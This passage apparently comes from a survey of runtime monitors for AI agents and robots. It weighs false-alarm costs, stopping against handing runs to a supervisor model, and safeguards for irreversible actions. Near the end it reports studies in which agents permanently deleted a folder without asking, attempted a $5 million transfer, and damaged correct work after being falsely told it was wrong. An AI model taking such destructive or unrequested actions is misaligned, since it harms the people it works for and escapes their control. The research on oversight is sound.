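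$$p>\frac{\text{disruption rate}}{\text{recovery rate}+\text{disruption rate}},$$

where the recovery rate is the share of failures that the corrections rescue and the disruption rate is the share of successes that they spoil. Their monitor ranked a failing run above a successful one with a probability of 0.94. Acting on its warnings nevertheless cut one model's success rate on HotpotQA questions from 64% to about 38%, because the model coped badly with interruptions.

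Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates on about 50 tasks before deployment. In a pilot on the text-based household tasks of ALFWorld, corrections turned 12% of failures into successes and 56% of successes into failures, so they would help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. The pilot agent failed 89% of the time, and corrections raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points in the full test. The 56% estimate came from very few successes, so a pilot of this size is reliable only for clear cases.

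Two runs with the same risk of failure can also differ in whether intervening would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restored ALFWorld agents to the same state and tried different responses from there. They trained a score to predict the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure. This reduced regret, the average loss compared with the best possible response, from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

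### RESCUE: accurate alarms that cost more than they save

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured the value of alarms for robots. They ran two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps. They restarted the runs they examined several times from each saved state, either letting the policy continue or using a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm paused, let go of any object and drew back before the policy resumed. The study covers 1,562 original runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 restarts.

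The restarts show how late a failing run could still have succeeded. Of 66 failures by OpenVLA-OFT on the main benchmark, only 14 contained a state from which continuing had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. With the recovery routine, 33 did. The last such state came early, at a median of step 44 for continuing and step 64 for recovery, in runs of 220 steps. With π0.5, however, continuing and recovery could each save 25 of 55 failures, and with two deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, recovery saved fewer failures than continuing.

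The researchers calculated the break-even false-alarm rate for the third response, stopping the run and resetting the scene. They counted a reset as one unit of cost and a typical successful run as a tenth of a unit. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining steps. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt that may itself fail.

The monitor in this calculation raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time. The researchers set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation runs.

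| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Recall | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Mean alarm step in failing runs | 133 | 129 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate on new runs | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even rate for a perfect detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm saves 87 steps on average, worth 0.09 units, while a false alarm costs 1.24 units. One false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones. Acting on the alarms raised the cost per completed task by 0.0835 units, or 28%, compared with never intervening. A false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would have been too high even for a detector that recognized every failure at step 0.

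On the two main benchmarks, none of the four kinds of monitor had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening. The usual measures of accuracy and timing had been favorable in 61 of 75 comparisons. One reason for those favorable results is that every failure in the study ran to the 220-step limit, so a score that only counted steps could identify the failures perfectly by the end. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimize cost instead, five of eight monitor and response combinations never raised an alarm. Responding to alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13 but didn't produce a clear gain.

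Stopping did help when failures were common. With the weakened policies, a monitor based on the policy's internal activations lowered the cost in three of six tests. The largest reduction was in the test where 34% of runs failed.

The break-even rates depend on the values assumed for a run and a reset. Valuing a typical successful run at half a reset instead of a tenth reduced the first monitor's loss but didn't eliminate it. The calculation doesn't include damage. If a failing robot might break something or hurt someone, an early stop saves far more than 87 steps, and a false-alarm rate of 5% might be easy to justify.

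### Stopping a desktop agent or handing over its run

Kumar and colleagues tested both responses with CURA's alarms. To estimate the effect of stopping, they replayed finished runs and cut each one off at its first alarm. The first three columns of the table give their results, with thresholds set on the same runs. The last column gives the additional tokens saved per additional task lost, relative to the row above.

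| Target false-alarm rate | Output tokens saved | Tasks fully solved | Average runs' worth of tokens saved per additional task lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping | 0% | 80.3% | |
| 2% | 17.7% | 78.7% | 11 |
| 5% | 23.1% | 76.2% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 28.3% | 72.3% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 36.9% | 64.3% | 1.1 |

A 2% target achieves more than half the saving of a 10% target and loses 1.6 percentage points of solved tasks instead of eight. Raising the target from 10% to 20% saves little more than the resources of one average run for each additional success lost, which isn't worthwhile unless the tasks are nearly worthless. A monitor that halts this agent therefore needs an α well below 10%.

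The second response handed flagged runs to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which acted as supervisor. The supervisor read the task, the plan and the recent steps, and could add a short correction or order a new plan, at most twice per run. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks this way, using the threshold for α = 20%. The alarm went off in 38 of the reruns, and 23 tasks succeeded. Having Claude Opus 5 write the plan for every rerun from the start also led to 23 successes, though not all on the same tasks.

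Supervision can also make a run fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The same threshold had flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs, and when the researchers reran those tasks under supervision, 38 succeeded again. With 23 tasks gained and eight lost, the number of successes rises from 290 to 305 of 361, or 84.5%. Stopping flagged runs at a 20% false-alarm rate would have reduced the share to 64.3%.

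The contrast between stopping and handing over is real, but the gain over the unmonitored agent is uncertain. A failed task may succeed on a second attempt without help, and Kumar and colleagues say that 13 changed outcomes in each group are consistent with this. That would leave ten recoveries against eight losses, and at least two of those losses also had nothing to do with the supervisor. The experiment had no group in which the supervisor stepped in at random moments, so it can't separate the value of CURA's timing from the value of a stronger model's advice. Stopping also saves tokens, while supervision adds calls to an expensive model.

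### Actions that can't be undone

All these calculations assume that a halt can still prevent some damage. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to reverse them: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that need costly compensation, and those that cannot be remedied. After an action of the last kind, an alarm can only prevent further damage.

Such actions can take a single step. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instruction moved from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking and deleted the archive it had just made. In another test, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. A monitor that waits for evidence to build up over several steps would have been too late in both cases.

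Raising α doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent in the flag example deletes important files six steps after it begins to fail. CUSUM with *h* = 7.6 would catch the failure in time only if the checker flagged all six steps. A rule that halts the agent after any two flags within four steps would catch it in about six steps on average, but would also halt 89% of healthy runs.

A better approach is to check the action before it runs. If a wrong deletion costs $10,000 and a review that would catch it costs $5, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.05%. If 5% of such deletions are mistakes, the agent should request a review unless the evidence favors a healthy run by more than 100 to 1. The e-process at α = 5% instead lets the agent proceed until the evidence favors a failing run by 20 to 1. A false-alarm rate near 100% can be the right choice here because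 each false alarm costs only $5.

Even when each action is checked separately, the total risk across many agents can grow large. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a shared risk budget. Before an action runs, its possible unrecoverable loss is subtracted from the budget, and the action is blocked if the budget would fall below zero. In a controlled study, separate checks let a group of agents exceed its risk limit by a factor of up to 48, while the budget kept every run within the limit when the losses were estimated correctly. Estimating those losses correctly remains an open problem.

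A runtime monitor can also control when such a check is active. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users told agents that their correct work was wrong, and the agents often damaged it in response. The most effective remedy checked the recent conversation for signs of this mistake and then blocked the next irreversible tool call. It reduced two measures of the resulting damage by about 74%. A false alarm blocks one irreversible call and leaves the rest of the run intact, so the operator can set a much higher α than for a halt.
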